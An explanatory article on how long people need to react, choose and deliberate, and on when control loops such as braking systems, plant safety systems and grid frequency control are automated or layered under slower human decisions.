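# Decision timescales across domains and which control loops require machine-speed action

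## How long do people need to react, choose and deliberate?

Many technical systems act without waiting for a person. A relay disconnects a short-circuited power line, a car brakes for an obstacle, and a program blocks a suspicious login. Sometimes nobody could act in time. In other cases a person would be fast enough, but no one qualified is there, there are too many decisions to make, or people cost more than software. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much time a situation allows and how much time people need. People need anywhere from about a fifth of a second, to press a button their finger is already resting on, to days, for a committee to reach a decision.

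Engineers describe such systems as control loops. A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring a system, choosing an action, carrying it out and measuring the result. A person can do any part of the cycle, and the driver of an ordinary car does nearly all of it.

If a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the driver has just under one second to see the child, understand the danger and press the brake pedal in time to stop short. The car covers 13.9 metres a second and needs 13.8 metres to stop, assuming it slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is ordinary for a dry road. The brakes must therefore take hold within 16.2 metres, or 1.17 seconds, and this example allows 0.2 seconds of that for braking force to build up. The remaining time is the decision window, defined as the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment at which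 acting still helps, minus the time taken by sensing, communication and the action itself. That last moment depends on whether the aim is to avoid a collision or to reduce the impact speed. A driver who needs 1.1 seconds hits the child at about 18 km/h, and one who needs 1.5 seconds does so at about 37 km/h.

Those 1.1 or 1.5 seconds are latency, the delay between a signal and the response to it. Throughput is the number of decisions that a person or a machine can make in a given time, however long each one takes. If one person watched camera pictures from twenty moving cars, with a brake button for each, throughput would be the problem, because children might appear in front of two cars at once. Nineteen more people would solve that problem, but no number of people would bring a single response much below a second. Machine-speed action is action completed sooner than an attentive, trained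 person could perceive, choose and act, so it is a solution when the human delay is too long. When throughput is too low, there may be other solutions, such as adding people.

### Reacting and choosing

People respond fastest in simple reaction tasks, where they expect one signal and make one response. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) tested 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65. Participants clicked a gaming mouse as fast as they could each time a bull's eye flashed to the left or right of a fixed point, for 120 flashes. The mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the lag of the screen and mouse. Using a separate finger-tapping test, the researchers estimated that detecting the flash took about 131 milliseconds and starting the movement took the rest. Reaction time rose by only 0.55 milliseconds per year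 of age. Even in this four-minute test, with nothing else to do, participants failed to give a valid response to about 3 per cent of the flashes. Earlier computer-based studies found means from 233 to 397 milliseconds, partly because their equipment was slower, so a difference of some tens of milliseconds between two studies means little.

Choosing takes longer. The classic evidence goes back to experiments that a German philosopher, Merkel, ran in 1885 and that *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts. The subject waited with ten fingers on ten keys and lifted the one that matched the numeral on display. The psychologist William Hick later saw in these data, and in his own, that response time grew with the logarithm of the number of options. Ray Hyman extended the work to signals of unequal probability. In its usual form the Hick-Hyman law reads

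RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

where RT is the mean response time, n the number of equally likely options, a the time that seeing and moving take whatever the choice, and b the extra time per bit of information. The "+ 1" is there because "no signal yet" counts as one more possibility.

Suppose the reaction time for n options is a + b log₂(n + 1), with a = 0.10 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds, values invented for illustration. One option gives 0.25 seconds, three give 0.40, seven give 0.55 and fifteen give 0.70. Each doubling of n + 1 adds 0.15 seconds, so the time reaches one second only at 63 options. Measured times for four options are somewhat longer than this formula gives. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* cites means of 556 and 728 milliseconds from two large studies with apparently identical procedures, and notes that hardware and software alone can shift such results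 by more than 100 milliseconds.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that some researchers found the law only in unpractised people, and saw no effect of the number of options after thorough training. Laming disputed the reading of the law as the capacity limit of a communication channel. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes his objection that a person who answers signals one at a time has no chance to use the coding on which Shannon's theorem depends. This objection concerns the explanation, not the finding that reaction time rises slowly as options are added. Picking from a list of known, clearly signalled options therefore takes little time. When a decision takes minutes, the number of options is rarely the reason, and people usually spend the time finding out what is happening.

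### Braking for a hazard

A driver has to do some of that finding out. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), an American toolbox for road safety practitioners, divides a driver's reaction time into detection, identification, decision and response, and ends it when the driver begins to turn the wheel or press the brake. The example above uses 1.1 seconds, which is roughly the mean that *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports for an unexpected object in tests on closed and open roads.

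For years, researchers quoted brake reaction times of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when the driver fully expects the signal, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, tested the idea behind these figures on recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. They measured urgency by looming, which is how fast the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view, divided by its apparent size. This ratio is roughly one divided by the time left to collision, so it is 0.5 per second when a car is 20 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres a second. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after looming reached a threshold, and sooner when looming increased faster.

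Markkula and colleagues conclude that drivers who seem slow to respond to a "hazard onset" picked out by a researcher are responding fairly quickly to the looming that comes later. Any decision window opens at the first *usable* sign of a hazard, and a brake light half-noticed at 80 metres may not be one. A system that makes the early sign usable, say with a warning, can gain more time than any training to brake faster.

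The sub-second figure applies only to drivers who are looking at the road. The researchers excluded 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of impact or closest approach, and 13 more in which the driver's eyes had been closed, possibly from drowsiness.

### Taking back control from an automated car

Research on automated cars has produced the largest body of timing data on people who are not watching the road. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the person may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request because it is approaching the limits of what it can handle. Takeover time is the interval from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is the interval from the request to the moment the car reaches its limit.

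*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgency explained a good part of that range, with means averaging 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones. The 19.79-second mean came from a test in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown, and they presumably took so long because they had the time. A long takeover time is therefore weak evidence that drivers need that long. Short times are also weak evidence of good performance, because drivers with little time tend to make abrupt, poor-quality manoeuvres.

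Takeover times may differ again on real roads. Only five of the 129 pooled studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculates an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

Means like these are a dangerous basis for design. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds reported with the 2.72-second mean measures variation between study means, not directly between drivers. Response times are also skewed to the right, because some people are far slower than average while nobody can be much faster. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) repeats an earlier review's complaint that most reporting still gives only means.

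Some drivers need much longer than the mean time to take over from an automated car. In one urgent simulator scenario that Liang and colleagues tabulate, older drivers in dense traffic, with no distracting task, took 3.41 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.39. If their times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, roughly one driver in twenty needs more than 6.0 seconds and one in a hundred more than 7.9. About one in fifty would not have touched the controls within 7 seconds, the most common time budget in the literature. Drivers also need time to act after touching the controls. In another experiment, at least four seconds had to remain to keep collisions to the target rate. If four of the seven seconds are reserved for this, more than half of these older drivers start too late. The two experiments used different scenarios, so that share is unreliable,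 but the calculation still suggests that time budgets should be well above the mean takeover time. Liang and colleagues find that the budgets studies recommend exceed the mean by 6 seconds on average.

A loop that acts once a year can tolerate a slow response in one case out of fifty, but a loop that acts in a million cars cannot. Accidents happen among these slow responses. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) describes collisions as outliers in the distribution of response times.

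Several ordinary circumstances slow drivers down. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the mean takeover time in the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected, and closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. Surprise also slows drivers. They were one second faster at the second takeover in an experiment than at the first, and participants know that something is going to happen, unlike an owner whose car has run without trouble for eight months. The spread also grows with the mean (the correlation was 0.82), so whatever slows the average driver slows the slowest drivers by more.

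### Experts who do not compare options

None of this involves much thought. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, found that even judging a complicated scene when lives are at stake often does not take far longer.

Researchers interviewed 26 American fire officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience, about one difficult or unusual incident each. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every point at which another course of action was possible. Of these 156 decision points, officers settled 122 (78 per cent) in under a minute, and many of those in under 30 seconds.

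At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew from that what to do, without considering a second option. Most officers did not feel that they had decided anything. The researchers had expected to hear about hard choices between alternatives, but fewer than 12 per cent of the decisions involved any side-by-side comparison.

A mismatch with a familiar pattern can also prompt a quick decision. One lieutenant led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back and put water on it. The water had too little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. Klein and colleagues attribute his decision to this mismatch, although he attributed it to a sixth sense.

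The study's times are estimates from memory, sometimes of events years earlier, and the coders counted answers such as "immediately" as under a minute. The researchers studied how officers decided and did not score how well they decided, though they noticed errors of judgement in some cases. The result therefore supports the claim that expert judgement can take less than a minute, but it does not show that fast judgement is as good as slow judgement. Fast judgement also depends on recognising the type of event from experience, which an operator cannot do with a failure they have never met.

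### Deliberation and approval

When recognition fails, people have to compare options or invent them. Even then, a single experienced commander usually decided within two minutes. Excluding one exceptional fire, Klein's officers reported 17 such decisions, of which eight took under a minute, seven took one to two minutes, and the other two took less than five.

The exceptional fire burned at an oil pumping station for almost a week. It was beyond the local firefighters' experience, several departments had to work together, and at first nobody was clearly in command. All nine of the study's decisions that took more than five minutes came from this fire. Many of the decisions there were made through consultation over several hours. Because the fire was both less familiar and handled by a larger group, it is impossible to tell how much each factor lengthened the decisions. Klein and colleagues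 suspect that the open weighing of options reflected how the group worked more than how any one person thought.

Coordination time is the time that several people or bodies need to share information, agree and carry out a joint action. In most approval chains, very little of it is spent thinking. For example, a technician who sees a fault at two in the morning may need a manager's consent to shut a plant down. Finding out who is on call takes 4 minutes, reaching that person 6, explaining the situation 8, answering a follow-up question 3, deciding 1, and passing on the order 1. These figures are invented, but the proportions should look familiar to people who have worked shifts. Because the decision takes only 1 of the 23 minutes, a manager who thinks twice as fast saves 30 seconds. Giving the technician authority to act would save about 20 minutes without any automation. If a committee has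 to meet to give approval, scheduling the meeting can extend the delay from minutes to days.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), a paper on autonomous weapons, argues that training can speed up intuitive judgement to a point but that nobody can speed up slow, reflective reasoning. Devitt gives no timings and concedes that psychologists dispute such a clean split between two kinds of thought. She proposes deliberating in advance. Patients write advance care directives for a time when they can no longer decide, and commanders could similarly settle beforehand what a fast system may do, after working through its choices in slowed-down simulation. The same approach applies outside weapons, since people choose every automatic trip setting in advance, when they have time to deliberate. Its weakness is that a directive covers only the cases its writers foresaw, which may not include a burning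 house with the fire in the basement.

### In the loop and on the loop

People can stay involved in a fast system in two main ways. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, and with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that includes both. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.

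The practical difference is that when the person is asleep, overloaded or out of reach, an in-the-loop system does nothing and an on-the-loop system goes ahead. In-the-loop approval also adds the person's full response time to the loop, including any time spent on coordination. On-the-loop supervision appears to avoid that delay, but the veto works only if the person can notice, understand and object before the action is complete. A driver who is looking at a phone and has two seconds to cancel an automatic manoeuvre has no effective veto.

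A supervisor of a reliable system may also watch for hours with nothing to correct, yet Cummings reports that people find it very hard to hold focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. (She also says every human has a neuromuscular lag of about half a second, but this is more than twice the entire simple reaction time that Woods and colleagues measured, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb.) Long, uneventful monitoring is itself tiring. Liang and colleagues distinguish fatigue, which boredom can cause in someone wide awake, from drowsiness, which dulls the senses and slows movement, and note that fatigue can turn into drowsiness.

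A tired supervisor may take over promptly but still control the system poorly. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of the driving literature, lists handheld tasks and silent failures, in which the automation drops out without warning, among the influences on takeover time. It lists fatigue and alcohol among the influences on how well drivers control the car afterwards. Measuring only the time until a driver touches the wheel can miss these effects. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis because so few studies had recorded it, and the longest takeover times in the published distributions are probably too short for a driver at the end of a night shift.

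The table gives typical times for people who are present and fit to act, unless a row states otherwise.

| Time | What people can do in it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 130 milliseconds | Detect an expected flash, without yet moving | Woods and colleagues, estimate |
| 210–230 milliseconds | Press one button at one expected signal | Woods and colleagues, means |
| 0.55–0.75 seconds | Choose among four known responses | *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, means |
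| 0.7–1.5 seconds | Brake, depending on expectation and urgency | Older values discussed by Markkula and colleagues |
| 2–4 seconds | Begin to take back control of an automated car | Zhang and colleagues, means by urgency |
| 5–15 seconds | Take back control with room to manoeuvre | Time budgets recommended in studies reviewed by Liang and colleagues |
| Under 1 minute | Recognise a familiar emergency and order a response | Klein and colleagues, 78 per cent of decisions |
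| 1–5 minutes | Compare or invent options, as one experienced commander | Klein and colleagues, the slower half of such decisions |
| Tens of minutes to hours | Reach, brief and consult several people | Klein and colleagues, one large fire; invented approval example |
| Days | Convene a committee or agree between organisations | Order of magnitude only, no measurement |

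## How can one tell whether a person is fast enough?

Whether a person is fast enough depends on how quickly the situation gets worse. Taking 30 seconds to decide is fast for a fire officer at a burning house but far too slow for a driver. Engineers compare a person's speed with the situation's in four main ways. A time budget suits a single action with a known deadline, such as closing a valve. For continuous correction, such as steering or balancing, engineers use control theory to set a limit on delay. Expected-value analysis helps when a fast machine makes more mistakes than a slower person. Nuclear and chemical plants also rely on fixed minimum times for operator action, because nobody can time operators in every possible accident.

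### The time budget

To draw up a time budget, the designer calculates the decision window and compares it with a high percentile of human response times, such as the 95th. Ninety-five out of 100 responses come within that time.

In a chemical plant, the first usable sign of a problem is often an alarm. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimated the time to harm for part of a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. They used the formula

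time to harm = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

In one scenario, a valve closes and cuts off the refrigerant that cools the gas going into a compressor. The gas normally leaves the compressor at 62°C, the alarm sounds at 80°C, and the design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rises by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), it reaches the limit 10 minutes after the alarm.

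The equipment uses up some of those minutes. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) gives typical delays of 5 to 40 seconds for a thermowell, the metal sleeve around a temperature sensor, and 0.5 to 2 seconds per inch of diameter for a shutdown valve. Allowing 40 seconds for the sensor and 20 seconds for a ten-inch valve leaves 9 minutes to decide.

Suppose that half of all operators would notice the alarm, find the cause and order the shutdown within 4 minutes. If their times follow a log-normal distribution with a typical spread (a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural logarithm), the 95th percentile is 10.7 minutes, and about one response in eleven comes too late. Setting the alarm at 70°C instead of 80°C would give operators 2.5 more minutes and cut the late responses to about one in twenty-five. It would also cause more false alarms, because 70°C is closer to the normal temperature.

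The calculation assumes a steady rate of change, which real plants rarely have, so Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates against a dynamic simulation. It also assumes that someone is at the controls, and that the response times come from similar people in similar conditions. This last assumption is usually the weakest, because measuring a 99th percentile directly takes hundreds of responses and few plants have had that many emergencies.

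### The delay limit

Some tasks need a stream of small corrections, each based on slightly old information. Suppose a deviation x would grow as e^(at) if left alone, and a controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation it measured T seconds ago:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

The strength of the correction, k, must exceed the deviation's growth rate, a, or the deviation keeps growing. If k is too large, the controller keeps correcting a deviation that has already gone, overshoots, and produces ever larger swings. The range of usable k shrinks as the delay, T, grows. When aT is 0.5, k can be between a and about 2.5a. When aT is 0.9, the upper limit is only about 1.17a, and when aT reaches 1, no value of k works.

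A deviation that grows as e^(at) doubles every 0.69/a seconds. Proportional correction with a total delay of T can stabilise it only if the doubling time is longer than 0.69T. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a person can stabilise a deviation that takes more than about 0.21 seconds to double. A control room that needs 10 minutes for each correction can stabilise one that takes more than about 7 minutes to double.

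Balancing a stick on the palm shows how a person's delay in reacting limits control. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, point out that short sticks are harder to balance than long ones. A light stick falls away from the vertical at a rate a = √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is about two-thirds of the stick's length, so a stick a quarter as long falls away twice as fast. Leong and Doyle prove that errors in what the person sees grow, in the worst case, by a factor of at least e^(aT), where T is the delay, however good the person's brain is at control. With a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, this factor is about 2.6 when l is one metre and about 6.5 when l is 25 centimetres.

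Leong and Doyle also suggest a test that separates slow muscles from slow processing. A hand shaken in front of a still head looks blurred, but a still hand looks much sharper when the head shakes at the same frequency. The same eye muscles are used in both cases, but a fast reflex drives them when the head moves, while tracking a moving hand depends on vision, which has a much longer delay. Poor sensing also makes control harder. A person who can see only the lower part of a long stick finds it harder to balance than a short stick whose tip is in view, so a badly designed display can make operators fail at a task they are fast enough to do.

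A system close to the limit of aT = 1 is stable only in theory. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) uses 0.33 as the practical limit, which means a doubling time of at least 2.1T. He calculates that a person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds can robustly balance a pendulum longer than about 50 centimetres, and that a machine with a camera taking 50 pictures a second can robustly balance one longer than 4 centimetres. The lag of 0.07 seconds looks optimistic. With a lag of 0.3 seconds, his formula gives a minimum length of 9 metres, yet people can balance broomsticks. His limit includes a margin suited to a reliable machine, and people can exceed it, though the pendulum will wobble and fall more often.

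Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, had 27 beginners balance a simulated stick with a computer mouse while the software added delays of up to 300 milliseconds. The shortest stick a person could balance for 20 seconds grew roughly with the square of the total delay, τ, as theory predicts, and the fit was good for 21 of the 27. The theoretical minimum length is ¾gτ², or about 1.1 metres for the average participant with no added delay. This minimum corresponds to an aT of 1.41, not 1, because the model assumes that people react to how fast the stick is tilting as well as to how far. All 27 participants needed longer sticks than the theoretical minimum, which Kovacs and colleagues attributed to errors in judging the tilt and in moving the hand.

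The limit of exactly 1 applies to simpler motion, in which speed depends only on position. *To react or not to react?* (2014) analyses a simulated stick that falls this way and finds that delay has little effect if it is short compared with the time scale of the fall. People may also get past the limit by predicting. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* models a balancer who allows for corrections already on their way, but *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* finds that people balancing a stick on a sliding cart do without such predictions. Even with prediction, the errors Leong and Doyle describe grow, by at least twentyfold in the worst case when aT is 3.

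None of this applies to a system that settles down by itself or that an operator can switch off. For example, a person who is free to catch the stick doesn't have to keep it balanced, so only the time budget matters.

### When the faster party makes more mistakes

If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off, the standard rule is that the pilot should brake if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. Pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) summarises his analysis of whether the pilot or a computer should have the authority to decide.

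In Inagaki's model, the sensor sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot can also misjudge the situation, because a blown tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms, and can hesitate when unable to tell whether the alert is true. Wrong decisions and late decisions both cause losses, which vary with the situation. Inagaki compared the expected loss after an alert, calculated by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

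He proved that the pilot should decide in some situations and the computer in others. Far below V1, the pilot should decide, because there is runway to spare and a moment's thought may reveal that an alert is false. When the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. This contradicts the widely held principle of automation design that a human must always have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, likewise argue that the principle is correct only in some contexts.

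The message "Engine failure" means "brake" below V1 and "continue" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it with little time to do so. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In later experiments, he and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

The same reasoning works with simple numbers. Suppose a machine always acts in time but is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. A person is wrong in 1 per cent of the cases in which they act in time, and is late in a share q of all cases. If a late decision costs as much as a wrong one, the person is the better choice when

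q + 0.01(1 − q) < 0.05

which means when q is below about 4 per cent. If lateness costs ten times as much as error, the person must be late in fewer than 0.4 per cent of cases. If it costs a tenth as much, the person can be late in up to 44 per cent and still be the better choice.

With these invented error rates, the older drivers in the takeover experiment would do better than the machine if they only had to touch the controls within 7 seconds, but much worse if they also needed 4 of those seconds to avoid the crash. The comparison assumes that people are just as accurate when hurried, which is doubtful. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, although braking unnecessarily and failing to brake rarely do the same harm.

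### Rules that write human time into design

In nuclear engineering, an operator action is "credited" if the safety analysis relies on someone performing it. The American standard on credited actions is the American Nuclear Society's ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its first version, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), gave designers criteria for deciding whether an operator could start or adjust a safety system or whether the system had to be automatic. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, describes these criteria as simple timing requirements for early design, with conservative margins. The 1994 edition has separate time intervals for diagnosis and action. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also contains methods for checking that operators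 meet the times.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains the related 30-minute rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). When a fault needs a protective response in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically so that the plant does not depend on human action. ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the plant signals the problem to the operator, while WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, counts them from the event that caused the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests a minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

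When checking whether operators can act in time, ONR requires designers to assume that they start no sooner than 30 minutes after the alert, or later if diagnosis takes longer. Suppose an analysis shows that operators will diagnose a fault 12 minutes after the alert and then need 5 minutes to act. They would finish at minute 17, but the designer has to assume they finish at minute 35. If the safety system has to start by minute 25, the design normally has to make it automatic, even though the operators would probably have started it in time.

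The 30-minute rule is poor evidence about human speed, and ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule exists because operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding what is happening. They may still step in early, for instance when a safety system fails to start, but the design should prevent them from turning off one that is working correctly.

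ONR also accepts shorter times where there is little to diagnose. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, and the right response is always to stop. The plant's complexity justifies the half hour more than the nature of human reactions does.

*Item B-17* describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered new criteria for operator actions. The 1982 assumptions were that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. At those rates, automation is the better choice early on even if the operator is never late. The NRC estimated that the industry and the regulator would spend $72 million on new criteria and the resulting automation, but warned that its benefit-to-cost ratio could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It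 closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because plants had meanwhile improved training, simulators and emergency procedures.

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, use similar minimum times. An international standard defines process safety time as the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Akintoye and Harrow count it from the alarm instead. They compared their estimates with a 2007 industry guideline that recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. The compressor scenario and two distillation column scenarios, one with rising pressure and one with falling liquid at the base, all fell well short of this. A safety analysis therefore could not count an alarm and an operator as effective protection in any of them.

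Even with 20 minutes to respond, operators are only modestly reliable. The safety consultancy exida, in *Saved by the Bell* (2009), assumes that they respond correctly 90 per cent of the time if they have more than 20 minutes, clear indications, proper training and someone always watching the process. That means they fail one time in ten, which reduces risk by a factor of 10. Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an alarm that a plant relies on for a larger reduction than that counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet a more demanding standard. The automation society ISA (2016) questions whether any designer could confidently assume that an operator fails only once in 100 alarms. The NRC assumed exactly that rate for practised operators under stress, so specialists' estimates of human reliability differ by a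 factor of ten.

### Five reasons for automating

If any of these tests shows that a person would be fast enough for an automated loop, then speed is not the reason it is automated. There are five common reasons to automate a loop, and only the first two concern the time available for a decision.

| Reason | Simple example | What would make a person sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Physical deadline | A relay disconnects a short-circuited power line | A redesign that slows the process down |
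| Competitive deadline | A program bids in the last second of an online auction | A rule that slows every bidder down |
| Unattended loop | A pump empties the bilge of a moored boat | A competent person on board |
| Volume | A filter sorts millions of e-mails | Enough people with nothing else to do |
| Cost | A machine opens the barrier of a car park | Cheaper attendants |

The first test is whether anyone would still automate the loop if a competent person were present, cheap, and not busy with other decisions. If not, the reason for automating it is whichever of those conditions is missing. The boat owner needs someone present, the e-mail provider needs people who aren't busy, and the car park needs cheap staff. If people would still automate the loop, the reason is one of the first two, a physical or a competitive deadline. The second test is whether the hurry would remain if every rival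 slowed down too. A short circuit would still destroy equipment just as fast, but bidders in an auction could take hours.

Designers often automate without asking whether a person would be fast enough. Inagaki describes two such strategies. In "leftover" allocation, designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to the operators. In "economic" allocation, they choose the machine or the human, whichever is cheaper. A designer who follows the leftover strategy may build a fast automatic loop for a decision that could have waited an hour.

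However, a yes doesn't prove that there is a deadline. If a fault allowed 25 minutes for a response, ONR would want that response automated even if a competent operator were sitting idle at the controls, because it expects mistakes rather than delay. Reliability is a legitimate reason to automate, but not a reason to act at machine speed. The time budget is still needed to tell whether a person would be late.

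Design choices can change how long a person has to act. ONR, for example, expects designers to provide enough cooling water that nobody has to start anything by hand early in an accident, and a bigger tank can extend a decision window from minutes to hours. The reason for automating a loop can also change after it is automated. If a factory automates a pump because night staff are expensive and then dismisses the night shift, the pump becomes an unattended loop. An inspector a year later will find nobody there to run it and may conclude that it always had to be automatic.

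## Why do engineers place fast loops under slow ones?

A person too slow to correct a disturbance can still be in charge of a system by setting the target for a faster loop that makes the correction. The usual form of this arrangement is cascade control, in which an outer loop supplies the setpoint, or target value, of an inner loop and moves no equipment itself.

When steam heats a tank of liquid, for example, the outer loop measures the liquid's temperature and sets a target for the steam flow. The inner loop measures the flow and adjusts the valve to meet that target. If the steam pressure drops, the inner loop opens the valve further within seconds, before the liquid has cooled noticeably. If the temperature controller adjusted the valve directly, it would not respond to the pressure drop until the liquid had cooled.

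According to Skogestad's (2023) review of control in the process industry, large chemical plants at first had one operator for each valve, and cascade control came into wide use in the 1930s. People still often make the decisions above the lowest control layer.

### Treating the inner loop as instantaneous

The time constant of a simple loop is the time it takes to complete 63 per cent of a correction. Suppose it is 5 seconds for the steam flow and 50 seconds for the temperature. The flow then settles before the temperature has moved much, so whoever designs the temperature loop can pretend that the flow always equals its setpoint. Whoever designs the flow loop can treat that setpoint as constant. This is timescale separation, and its mathematical form is called singular perturbation. Write x for the slow quantity and y for the fast one:

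dx/dt = f(x, y)

ε · dy/dt = g(x, y)

Here ε is a small number, roughly the fast loop's time constant divided by the slow one's. Setting ε to zero turns the second equation into g(x, y) = 0. Solving that for y and substituting the result into the first equation leaves one differential equation instead of two. This shortcut works only if y settles on its own when x is held fixed, and it does not describe the first moments, when y is still moving.

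For a basic cascade, let e be the temperature's deviation from its target and y the correction that the inner loop delivers:

τ₁ · de/dt = y

τ₂ · dy/dt = −e − y

If the inner time constant τ₂ is negligible, y equals −e and the deviation dies away smoothly with time constant τ₁. Otherwise, the deviation oscillates unless τ₁ is at least 4τ₂. Skogestad derives this limit and adds that the inner loop has completed 98 per cent of a change after four time constants. His rule of thumb is a ratio of at least 4, preferably 10. *Five Rules*, a teaching handout, gives 5.

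Skogestad warns that loops start to resonate at a ratio of 3 or less. The effect is mild in the two equations above, with an overshoot of less than 1 per cent at a ratio of 3 and about 16 per cent at a ratio of 1. But real loops also contain delays that these equations omit, and their behaviour changes as they age. If a sticking valve doubles τ₂, a ratio of 10 drops to 5, which is harmless, but a ratio of 4 drops to 2, which is in the range Skogestad warns about.

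Each added layer must be slower than the one below it, so a wide ratio between layers makes the top layer slow. With a ratio of ten, three steps lead from a 0.1-second loop to a 100-second loop. This is a drawback for a designer who wants a quick response from the top layer, but it also lets people run systems far faster than themselves, since an experienced commander can compare options in 100 seconds.

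Layers let engineers use a different model for each task. Unless the layers' timescales overlap, Skogestad sees little economic gain in replacing them with the single large controller that academic researchers often propose.

### The ladder of grid frequency control

The large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. When customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes the control layers that correct this drop. It reproduces a recording, made after a European generation outage in December 2004, that shows three of these layers acting in turn.

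The earliest response needs no controller. The spinning generators cover the shortage from their rotational energy and slow down as they do so. If this energy could supply the whole grid for 4 seconds, a typical value, suddenly losing 2 per cent of generation makes the frequency fall by 0.125 hertz per second. At that rate, the frequency would be 1 hertz low after 8 seconds, which is about the point at which relays in Europe start disconnecting customers.

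Governors stop the fall within seconds by letting more steam or water into the turbines. They push in proportion to the deviation, so they need some deviation to keep pushing, and the frequency settles a little below normal. Automatic generation control (AGC) removes the remainder over tens of seconds to minutes by raising the generators' power setpoints. Each area of the grid has its own AGC, which works on a quantity called the area control error:

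ACE = ΔP + b · Δf

ΔP is the area's net export of power minus the scheduled export, Δf is the frequency deviation, and b is a weight, in megawatts per hertz, that the area's operator chooses.

Suppose two identical areas, A and B, are connected, and demand in A rises by 50 megawatts. The governors in both areas respond equally, so B sends 25 megawatts to A. If b matches the strength of each area's governor response, the frequency term is −25 megawatts in both. Adding this to the change in each area's exports gives an error of −25 − 25 = −50 megawatts in A and 25 − 25 = 0 in B. A's AGC therefore raises output by 50 megawatts and B's does nothing, although neither measures demand in A.

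This arithmetic assumes the governors have already finished responding. Dall'Anese and colleagues simulated such a pair of areas, with b 20 per cent too high in one and 10 per cent too low in the other. A model that treated the governors as instantaneous closely matched the full model after the initial transient, and both errors still went to zero. In their model, this happens for any positive b if AGC is slow enough.

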